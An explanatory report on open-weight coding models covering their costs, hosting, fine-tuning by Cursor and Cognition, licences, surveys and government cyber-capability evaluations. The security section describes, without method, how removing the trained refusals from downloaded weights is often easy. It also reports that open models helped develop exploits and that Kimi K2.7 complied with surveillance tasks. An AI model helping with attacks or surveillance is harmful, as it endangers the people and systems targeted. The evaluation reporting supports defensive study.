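In July, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on the Intelligence Index and Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75, though not all of those tasks are programming. Suppose, for illustration, that Kimi K3 succeeds 55% of the time and Claude Fable 5 succeeds 70%.

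| Cost of reviewing one attempt | Kimi K3, per success | Claude Fable 5, per success |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.71 | $3.93 |
| $5.70 | $12.07 | $12.07 |
| $20 | $38.07 | $32.50 |

Kimi K3 is cheaper if reviewing each attempt costs less than about $5.70, or roughly four minutes of a developer's time at $80 an hour. Most patches to a real project probably take longer than that to review. If tests can check the work automatically, as with some data conversions, review costs almost nothing and Kimi K3 costs less than half as much.

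The break-even point depends heavily on the assumed gap in success rates. If Kimi K3 succeeded 65% of the time, it would stay cheaper until a review cost about $22.60. At 40%, it would stay cheaper only until a review cost $1.47. A cheap model therefore makes most sense for easy tasks, where weaker models succeed nearly as often as strong ones.

The formula also leaves out the cost of finishing the tasks that the agent fails. With the original assumptions, Kimi K3 saves $1.81 per attempt compared with Claude Fable 5 but leaves 15 more tasks in every hundred unfinished. If finishing one by hand costs more than $12, Claude Fable 5 is cheaper even when review is free.

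FrontierCode scores give a rough idea of how current models compare, since the test measures whether a maintainer would accept a change. The calculation below treats the score as the success rate, uses the cost per task from the November index and assumes $20 for each review:

- GPT-6.2 Sol (extra high): ($0.90 + $20) / 0.40 = $52
- Claude Fable 5.2 (high): ($7.51 + $20) / 0.49 = $56
- Kimi K3.1 Pro: ($2.94 + $20) / 0.22 = $104

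The costs are averages over all three tests in the index, so the true costs for FrontierCode tasks will differ. The scores also understate how many patches pass. In Artificial Analysis's version, a patch that meets every blocking requirement earns between 70% and 100% of the marks, so Kimi's score of 22 means that between 22% and 31% of its patches passed. Even 31% is well below GPT-6.2 Sol's minimum of 40%. At $20 a review, running the model is a small part of the total cost, so which model is cheapest depends on the success rate.

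### Can a cheap model simply try again?

A common argument for cheap open-weight models is that users can run them several times for the price of one run of a leading closed model. If a model solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)³. MiniMax-M2.7, an open-weight model, solves about 75.5% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt. Using that average as p gives a predicted 98.5% in three attempts.

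Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *SWE-VERIFIER* and got 82.2%. That figure assumes a judge that always picks a working patch if there is one. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rose from 72.6% to 80.6%, whereas the formula predicts 97.9%.

The prediction fails because tasks differ in difficulty. Extra attempts can only help with tasks that the model fails the first time, and on those its chance of success is usually well below average. The following made-up mix of 500 tasks would give almost exactly MiniMax's results:

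- 333 tasks that it always solves
- 89 tasks that it solves half the time
- 78 tasks that it never solves

With one attempt at each task, the model solves about 378, or 75.5%. With three attempts, it solves seven eighths of the middle group, which brings the total to about 411, or 82.2%. More attempts could raise the total to at most 422, or 84.4%.

Real users don't have a perfect judge to pick the best patch. When MiniMax-M2.7 chose among its own three patches, it solved 75.85% of the tasks at 3.5 times the cost of a single attempt. The gain of 0.4 points is smaller than the normal variation between runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose a little better and reached 74.3%, at 4.2 times the cost. A person who chooses has to read up to three patches instead of one.

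Retrying works much better when a user's tests reliably show whether a patch is correct, because the user can stop at the first success. In the made-up mix, they would need about 1.45 attempts per task instead of three. Each extra task solved would take about seven more runs, compared with 30 if the model always made three attempts. Seven runs of an inexpensive model may well be worth paying for.

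Zou and colleagues propose checking individual steps instead of whole attempts. They trained a small model, based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B, to score each command before the agent runs it. If the score is low, the agent suggests alternatives and the small model picks the best. With MiniMax-M2.7, this happened at about 3.4% of steps, and the method raised the success rate to 77.2% and the cost by 9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 74.3% at 13% higher cost, about the same success rate as it had achieved by choosing between three full attempts.

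Those costs treat the small model as free to run, and the gain of 1.7 points for each agent is not much larger than the variation between runs. When MiniMax-M2.7 compared alternatives at every step, its cost more than tripled and it solved no more tasks. So extra attempts or checks can gain a cheap model a few points, but they don't make up the difference between a weak model and a strong one on hard tasks.

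### Three sizes of hardware

Some open-weight models can run on a laptop or desktop. In *Using Local Coding Agents*, Raschka tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. With a 50,000-token context, it needed up to 30 gigabytes of memory and generated about 40 tokens a second on a recent Mac Mini and 30 on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer. Raschka considers anything above 20 to 30 tokens a second reasonable for agents, and says GPT-5.5 runs at about the same speed at high effort.

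*State of Local Agents* (scaryrawr, 2026) reports rough measurements in which the same Qwen model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits, generated about 108 tokens a second. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 is smaller but generated only 28, because it uses all its parameters for every token, while the larger model uses about 3 billion. Sessions were slowest at the start, when the computer had to process the harness's long opening prompt.

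A model of this size is much less capable than the leading models. In September, Mozilla put the best model that runs on a single graphics processor 23 points below the top of the Intelligence Index. Raschka found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed three of five short tests of an agent's judgement. In one failure, it asked the user for clarification when it should have opened a file. Cohere's North Mini Code, which is about the same size, passed one, and the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B passed none. Five tests are too few to rank the models, but Raschka still does most daily work with Codex and Claude Code.

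A single server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs has about 1.1 terabytes of GPU memory. That is enough to hold GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, at 8 bits per parameter, or DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, at 4 bits. According to Mozilla, the loss at this size is ten points.

A model's speed on a server depends on how many agents share the server. Artificial Analysis hosts GLM-5.3-Flash itself when it compares harnesses, and the model took 1.2 hours per task in OpenCode. GPT-6 Luna, running on OpenAI's service, took 20 minutes per task but scored 23, compared with 39 for GLM-5.3-Flash.

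Someone with a cluster of at least 64 processors, the size Moonshot AI recommended for Kimi K3, can run the strongest open-weight models. They give up only the lead that the best closed models hold, which Mozilla put at three points on the general index in September. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes 39 minutes per Intelligence Index task on Moonshot AI's ordinary service. A "High Speed" version gets the same score in 16 minutes per task, so how long users wait depends heavily on how the host runs the model.

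### When self-hosting is cheaper

Hosts can keep their hardware busy day and night with requests from many customers. A company that runs its own copy pays for every idle hour, so self-hosting saves money only if enough agents are working at once:

break-even number of agents = hourly hardware cost / hourly cost of one agent on a hosted service

On the November index, Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2.94 for a task lasting 42 minutes, or about $4.20 an hour. At $2 per processor-hour, the rate in SERA's training budget, 64 processors cost $128 an hour. The company would need about 30 agents running around the clock to break even. If the agents ran only 40 hours a week while the cluster stayed on, the company would need about 127. These figures exclude staff costs and hold only if the cluster could run that many agents at the hosted speed.

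Self-hosting is harder to justify for cheaper models. An agent using GLM-5.3-Flash costs about 50 cents an hour at hosted prices, so an eight-processor server at $16 an hour would need to run 32 agents constantly to break even. Most small teams would save money by using a hosted service, though some will pay extra to keep their code on site.

For individuals, the cheaper option depends mainly on whether they already own a suitable computer. If they do, a local model costs little more than electricity. If they don't, a $2,000 machine would take more than 3,300 tasks to pay for itself compared with a hosted model at $0.60 per task, and the model it runs would probably be weaker.

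## Access, customisation and use in practice

Small teams seldom save money by running an open-weight model on their own hardware, so the reason to hold the weights is mainly control. The holder decides where the code goes, which version of the model runs and how it is trained further, and no supplier can switch it off. Companies that sell coding agents have made the best-documented use of this control. Cursor and Cognition both built commercial models by further training Moonshot AI's Kimi models, and reported gains of about 5 to 25 points over the originals on most tests. Among developers in general, open models are more widely used than closed ones but reach production less often.

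### When a supplier cuts off access

In August 2026, OpenAI decided to stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several developers, after Elon Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. This gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, but no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

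OpenAI's reason was that Musk's companies had broken agreements with it before. After Musk bought Twitter, it broke its contract with OpenAI, and Musk admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Both companies are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI could cancel the Cursor contract only within a limited time after a change of owner, so waiting to see how SpaceX behaved would probably have meant losing the chance. OpenAI acknowledged that its decision would most affect developers who relied on its models in Cursor.

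Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reported on 3 December that a new deal keeps OpenAI's models in Cursor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build.

Anthropic had made a similar decision in June 2025, when it cut most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, another coding tool. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's chief executive complained that Anthropic gave less than five days' notice. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, such as China, wherever those companies operate. It argued that Chinese law could force them to share data with the state, and that they could use Claude to develop rival models.

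All three decisions depended on who owned the customer, not on what its programmers had done. A company with no link to a rival or to China faces less direct risk, but it can still lose access to a model if someone else buys the tool it uses to reach that model.

Cursor was better protected than most because it had its own model, Composer, built on open weights. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, the current version, Composer 2.5, scores 63.2% on the company's internal benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 64.3% at a high effort setting. The gap is wider on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 69.3% to 82.7%, though the GPT-5.5 score comes from OpenAI's own tests. Losing OpenAI's models would have hurt Cursor's customers, but they would still have had a working agent.

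### Private code and fixed versions

Privacy depends mainly on where the model runs. A programmer who uses Kimi through Moonshot AI's service is sending code to another company, just as a Claude user is. Published weights let the programmer choose a different host or, with enough hardware, run the model themselves. Not every large model needs a data centre. In January, Willison expected Kimi K2.5, a 595-gigabyte download, to run on two $10,000 Mac Studio computers, because the same set-up had worked with earlier Kimi models of that size.

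Mozilla reports that cost and privacy are developers' top reasons for choosing a model. The Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for open source, gives the ability to audit and modify the model as another reason in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. But it is hard to find named companies that run coding agents entirely on their own machines, or that have fine-tuned one on private code and published the results. The Django and SymPy specialists described earlier are the nearest thing to a public test, but they used public code.

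Closed providers answer the privacy concern with contracts. Mozilla lists three things that closed models offer by default as an advantage: SOC 2 reports (an outside auditor's examination of a company's security controls), terms that meet HIPAA (the American law on health data), and zero data retention (a promise not to store what customers send). A company that relies on these has to trust the provider, but a company that runs its own model has to secure the servers and satisfy its own auditors, which may be harder for a small firm than signing a contract.

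Some closed providers have also sold customisation. In 2024, for example, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o through its service. Customers supplied examples and got a private version of the model, but they could not move it off OpenAI's machines or keep it running after OpenAI retired it.

The use of a fixed version is easier to document. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cognition trained SWE-1.6 from the same pre-trained model as SWE-1.5, and that an early version scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-bench Pro. Because the base had not changed, Cognition could credit the improvement to its own training. Cursor likewise still sells a model based on Kimi K2.5, although Moonshot AI has since released K2.6, K2.7, K3 and K3.1 Pro.

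Customers of these products don't get the same stability. Cursor says it trains Composer with online reinforcement learning, using real users' reactions as the reward, and releases improved versions several times a day. The open base model stays fixed, but a programmer may be using a different version of Composer in the afternoon than in the morning. Users can't keep an old copy, because Composer 2.5 is available only through Cursor.

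### Commercial models built on open weights

The makers' own statements establish the bases of most of these models. The table gives the improvements they measured, all in their own tests.

| Model | Maker | Open base | Measured improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | 36.0% to 61.3% on CursorBench |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | 52.2% (Composer 2) to 63.2% on a harder CursorBench |
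| SWE-1.6, early version | Cognition | Same unnamed base as SWE-1.5 | 11% over SWE-1.5 on SWE-bench Pro |
| SWE-1.7 | Cognition | Kimi K2.7 | 30.1% to 42.3% on FrontierCode 1.1 |
| SWE-2 | Cognition | Kimi K3 | 44.2% to 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 |

Cognition described the base of SWE-1.5 only as "a strong open-source model". When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5. Its co-founder Aman Sanger conceded that this was a mistake after outsiders had identified the base. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, congratulated Cursor and said the company was using the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

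### How Cursor made Composer 2

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the team selected and trained its model. The team chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing how well candidate models predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, how well they kept track of a program's state and how efficiently they would run. It then trained the model in two phases.

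The first phase was more pre-training, on text that was mostly code. The team did most of this on passages of about 32,000 tokens, then a shorter stretch on passages of up to 256,000, and finished with a brief round of fine-tuning on coding tasks. To test whether this phase helped, the team gave a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of it, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that were better at predicting code then received more reward. Three versions of one small model are limited evidence, but they support including the first phase.

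The second phase was reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools and harness that customers use. As well as rewarding correct code, the team penalised habits that annoy users, such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished, and watched for new ones. At one point the model began writing long chains of reasoning into code comments. Customers of a closed model can instruct it to avoid such a habit, but training the habit out requires access to the weights.

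Cursor's results suggest that reinforcement learning can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. During training, Composer's average success rate rose, and so did the chance that at least one of several attempts would succeed. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already reach, but in that case the second figure should have stayed about the same.

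How much the work gained depends on the test:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI's figures | – | 73.0% | 50.8% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5.4, tested by Cursor | 63.9% | 76.8% | 66.5% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scores 8.6 points higher than Kimi K2.5 when Kimi K2.5 is run in Cursor's harness, but less than a point higher than the score Moonshot AI reported for Kimi K2.5. Most of the 8.6-point gain may therefore come from learning to use Cursor's tools. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 leads by 11 points even against Moonshot AI's reported score.

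The largest gain, 25 points, is on CursorBench, which is also the test most like Composer's training. The benchmark's tasks come from real sessions of Cursor's engineers. The median task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two public benchmarks, and its description is only 390 characters long. In one example, an engineer complains that a program reported failure after its second and third attempts had succeeded. The agent gets the code and a set of server logs containing unrelated warnings. It has to work out that an old error persisted between attempts because of how a tool called esbuild converted the code to an older form of JavaScript.

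This imitates office work better than a tidy bug report does, but outsiders haven't seen the tasks. Cursor also wrote the test, built the harness and trained the model to work in it, so the result mainly shows how well a company can fit an open model to its own product, which was Cursor's aim. The later model also has some outside support. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its coding agent index and first on a set of hard SWE-bench Pro tasks.

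Cursor says that 85% of the computing used to make Composer 2.5 went into its own training. If so, Cursor used nearly six times as much as Moonshot AI had used on the base. This share doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from Cursor's training, which could not have started without a capable base. Cursor no longer plans to rely on an existing base and is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times the total computing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the division had already trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor. Open weights helped Cursor reduce its dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic, but it now depends on its owner.

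### What Cognition added to Kimi

For SWE-2, released on 10 September, Cognition tripled the number of practice environments it used for reinforcement learning and trained the model to control its own costs. The reward for each attempt was

R = S − λₑC

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is what the attempt cost, and λₑ sets how heavily cost counts at effort level e. Suppose λₑ is 0.05 per dollar at high effort and 0.3 at low effort. A success costing $2 earns 0.9 at high effort but only 0.4 at low effort, so the model learns to spend freely in one setting and finish quickly in the other. These numbers are invented, but Cognition did set a separate penalty for each effort level and trained all the levels in one run.

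SWE-2 scored about 4.5 points higher than its base model, Kimi K3, on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, and nearly 6 points higher on FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4. SWE-1.7 had gained 12 points over its own base on FrontierCode. SWE-2 probably gained less because Moonshot AI had already given Kimi K3 a lot of reinforcement learning for coding.

Newer bases can also make this work obsolete. SWE-2 scored 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 4 in September. Less than two months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the same base, scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Moonshot AI's own tests. The same had happened to SWE-1.7. Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin* reports that the unmodified Kimi K3 scored 58.2% on a longer version of FrontierCode 1.1, compared with 54.6% for SWE-1.7. A company that customises an open model therefore has to keep repeating the work or risk a free model overtaking its own.

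Cognition also used training to change what the model would agree to do. The day after launching SWE-1.7, Cognition stated that Kimi K2.7 had completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns, and that it had trained SWE-1.7 specifically to be more trustworthy. In one surveillance scenario, Cognition found that Kimi K2.7 complied in all eight attempts and SWE-1.7 refused in all eight. That difference is too large to be chance, but eight attempts are too few to estimate SWE-1.7's refusal rate precisely, since a model that refused only 70% of the time would still refuse all eight about once in 17 tries.

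Narrow tasks may offer a more lasting reason to customise. Cognition wanted a tool that finds bugs while a programmer works, and it first tried open and closed models off the shelf. Those that were accurate enough were too slow and expensive to run on demand, so the company used reinforcement learning to train an open model for that one job. A general model that later becomes as accurate may still be slower.

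### What the Kimi K3 licence allows

A licence limits what users may do with a model's weights. Willison (2026) compares Moonshot AI's licences, which have become stricter. The Kimi K2 licence of July 2025 added one condition to the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display "Kimi K2" prominently. The Kimi K2.5 licence had the same condition, but with that model's name.

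The Kimi K3 licence requires a company that sells access to the model as a service to make a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if its revenue exceeds $20 million a year. Under the earlier licence, the revenue limit was twelve times higher, and companies that exceeded it had to display a name rather than negotiate an agreement. The blog Interconnected calls the new threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

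The new clause applies to companies that sell access to Kimi K3. A cloud company earning $30 million a year needs an agreement of this kind before it can sell access, but a start-up host earning $5 million does not. A bank with billions in revenue can download the model and run it for its own programmers without one.

Companies that run the model themselves therefore lose little. Those that pay a host to run it may lose some of the protection that open weights usually give, because Moonshot AI can decide which large hosts compete with its own service and on what terms. If few large hosts sign an agreement with Moonshot, customers will find it harder to escape a price rise by switching hosts than they would with a model under a plain MIT licence.

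Hosts can add their own conditions. Databricks' terms for the Kimi models on its platform forbid customers from using the models or their output to train or distil anything that competes with Kimi. That would rule out a common use of open-weight models, which is training other models on their output. Someone who downloads the weights has to follow the licence but has not agreed to Databricks' terms. So whether someone may train on a model's output can depend on how they access the model as well as which model it is.

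### What developers report using

In May 2026, Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% of them used open models and 71% used closed models. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones.

Of the developers using open models, 51% ran them in production, meaning in a live product, compared with 63% for closed models. The difference is smaller across the whole sample because more developers used open models. About 40% of all the developers ran an open model in production (0.79 × 0.51) and about 45% ran a closed one (0.71 × 0.63). The 12-point gap is a good measure of how much less often projects with open models reach production, but it overstates the difference in how many developers depend on each type.

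Mozilla also lists the difficulties that developers named with open models, based on a weighted sample of 1,411:

| Difficulty | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Evaluation, fine-tuning or integration | 18% each |
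| Poor documentation | 17% |
| Inadequate model performance | 17% |

Cost is the difficulty developers name most often with open models, but it doesn't seem to be why they stop using them. In a sample of 1,410, Mozilla compared developers who had stopped using open models with those who still used them. The two groups were about equally likely to name cost and compliance, but those who had stopped were more likely to name operational problems, the work of keeping a model running. A quarter of developers find privacy and compliance difficult with open models, even though privacy is one of the main reasons for choosing them.

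SlashData and Mozilla conclude that the production gap comes from missing tools rather than weak models or small budgets. Their main evidence is a comparison across company sizes, based on data from 954 professional developers. The share of closed-model users who use the models in production rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while the share for open models stays between 53% and 57%. SlashData argues that large companies would have overcome the obstacle if it were money or expertise.

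However, large companies also have purchasing rules, and many want a supplier that accepts legal responsibility, supplies audit reports and provides support. Closed providers sell all of this with the model, so better open-source tools would not necessarily persuade those companies to switch. The flat line for open models is as consistent with this explanation as with SlashData's.

Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it has an interest in the matter. Its chief technology officer introduces the report by comparing today's AI companies to the one that once tried to control access to the web. The production gap is more believable because reporting it doesn't help Mozilla's cause. The report's explanation for the gap does suit that cause, since it implies that open models are already good enough and need only better support.

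The survey shows that many developers can work with open models, but not how many use them to write their software. A developer might, for example, use an open model in a shop's customer-service chatbot but write the chatbot's code with Claude.

### Why OpenRouter's figures mislead

Usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many developers through a single account, seem to show that open models are more widely used than closed ones. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models by token volume had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla. DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly text requests on 3 August, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place. DeepSeek's requests had grown 12.6-fold since September 2025, while Google's had grown threefold.

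The top-ten count is a poor guide to overall share. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* states that open models accounted for a third of all tokens in the July edition, which analysed 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic (Carey, 2026, *Mozilla Report*).

Even that share covers only requests sent through OpenRouter. It leaves out programmers with a Claude Code or Codex subscription, who normally connect directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, and large companies, which may buy closed models through their cloud providers. It also leaves out open-weight models that companies run on their own servers. The missing closed-model use is probably much larger, given how many programmers use the closed-model developers' own agents. People who sign up for a service that makes switching easy are also likely to care more than most about price, which favours cheap open models.

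Counting tokens adds another distortion, because some open-weight models use far more of them to do the same work. If programmers gave GLM-5.3 and GPT-6.2 Sol the same number of tasks, GLM-5.3 would account for 84% of the tokens at the rates Artificial Analysis measured in November, and its results would be worse.

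## Security tests of open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a strong coding model can also use it to find weaknesses in other people's software. Britain's AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that in July 2026 the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at attacking computer systems, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Open-weight and closed models differ more in their safeguards than in their ability. In most tests, open-weight models helped develop attacks without refusing, and their developers cannot stop someone from misusing a private copy.

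### Why coding skill carries over

Many security flaws are ordinary bugs that an outsider can take advantage of. An attacker needs the same skills that a coding agent uses to repair a bug, such as finding the faulty code and reproducing the failure, and can use the same harness. The work differs mainly at the end, when the attacker writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) instead of a repair.

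Defenders benefit from the overlap too. In February 2026, the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser. According to Anthropic, that was more than all sources had reported in any single month of 2025. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity.

It is less clear how far programming skill carries over to security work without special training. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August, specifically for security work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Yet it promoted the model as "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which implies that the security skill came with the programming. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at developing exploits, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超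 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports. SemiAnalysis notes that the two models have the same base model, so the whole improvement came from later training.

### Safeguards that need a service

The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse harmful requests and put safeguards around it. Automatic filters check requests, staff look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and the company can close an attacker's account. If someone gets past a safeguard, the developer can fix the safeguard for every user at once. In the worst case, the developer can withdraw the model.

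All the safeguards around the model depend on requests passing through the developer's machines. A person who runs a downloaded copy sends the developer nothing, so the developer has no requests to monitor and no account to close. Withdrawing the model doesn't affect copies already downloaded.

Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so users who download the model get them too. Anyone who can change the weights can also remove the refusals, which AISI says is often easy.

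Z.ai and other hosts can still monitor customers who use GLM-5.3 through their services. Z.ai also held back the model's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and it gave trusted partners early access. The delay gave defenders a short head start, but Z.ai could not control private copies once it published the weights.

### AISI's July tests

AISI ran two kinds of test. One consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as breaking weak encryption or finding a flaw in a website. AISI judged 18 of them suitable for a technically minded person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for someone with three to ten years, and eight for someone with more. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

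At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Eight tasks are too few to say much about expert work, but AISI found the same matches between models on a larger set of 96 tasks with 20 times as many tokens allowed.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

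On this longer job, GLM-5.2 got no further than Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model in security even at release. DeepSeek's lag on this network was therefore at least seven months, so AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek.

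AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the security skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long job.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. AISI compared the cost of tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt.

| Pair | Model | 100-million-token network run | Task that both models always solved |
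|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| 1 | GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

These costs are estimates from the developers' list prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere. Even after DeepSeek's August price rise, a network run would cost less than $6. The comparison is with older Claude models, and some newer closed models are much cheaper for the work they do.

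### Kimi K3 on two harder tests

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, using The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In each task, the agent receives a flawed version of V8 and the official fix, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns marks for 16 kinds of progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control.

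The table combines results from UK AISI and CAISI with the more exact ExploitBench scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached on the simulated network, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

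Kimi K3 earned 32% of the available marks but completed none of the 41 attacks, so its true success rate on similar tasks is probably below about 7%.

The leading models had improved quickly. In the assessment of GLM-5.2 that CAISI published two weeks earlier, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%. Kimi K3 was far behind the newest models but only about six points behind Opus 4.8. The two sets of scores aren't exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the joint test than in CAISI's own.

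As in CAISI's software tests, the American models ran without the safeguards that ordinary customers get, so the 76% measures what those models can do. A customer who tried the same tasks would probably be refused or blocked. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the work, so the gap between the two kinds of model is smaller for an ordinary attacker than the table shows.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

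Small differences in reliability have a large effect over 32 steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completed each one 93% of the time would finish the chain in about one run out of ten. At 99%, it would finish about seven out of ten. Under the 93% assumption, Kimi K3 would reach step 12 on average, but it reached step 17, probably because the later steps are harder. Still, the calculation suggests that modest progress on single steps could make finishing the chain common instead of occasional.

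Kimi K3's weakness at exploits is surprising, because it came within a few points of the leading closed models on ordinary command-line work. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain it. Anthropic blocks advanced requests about attacks, so a developer that trained on Claude's output would get plenty of programming examples but very few of offensive security. This is plausible but untested. A simpler explanation may be that Moonshot AI did less security training. GLM-5.3 improved greatly after Z.ai trained it for security, even though its base model was unchanged.

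### Why the lag estimates differ

In October, Epoch AI made its own estimate using a security version of its capability index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, identified GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model and estimated that it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Type of test | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|
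| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Combined security score | 4 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Security index | 6–7 |

Part of the difference comes from the tests. GLM-5.2 was further behind on one long attack than on many short tasks, although this is uncertain because AISI used few networks. Long tests by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, suggest the same pattern. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out attacks with several dependent stages, an ability it had first seen closed models begin to develop eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2.

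The starting date may also explain some of the difference. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's announcement was mid-January to mid-February, around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. But AISI and CAISI had already put the much weaker GLM-5.2 at Opus 4.6's level. Six to seven months before Epoch AI's estimate of 16 October was mid-March to mid-April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. This later period fits GLM-5.3's other results better. If Epoch AI counted from October, the lag was four or five months when GLM-5.3 came out, close to AISI's figure.

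Developers' own results suggest an even shorter lag. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench, within three points of CAISI's score for Mythos Preview, a model four months older. On CyberGym, another security benchmark, Z.ai's score of 84.5% is slightly above the 83.8% reported for the newer Claude Mythos 5, which would mean there is no lag. Z.ai chose which scores to publish, so the independent estimates deserve more weight.

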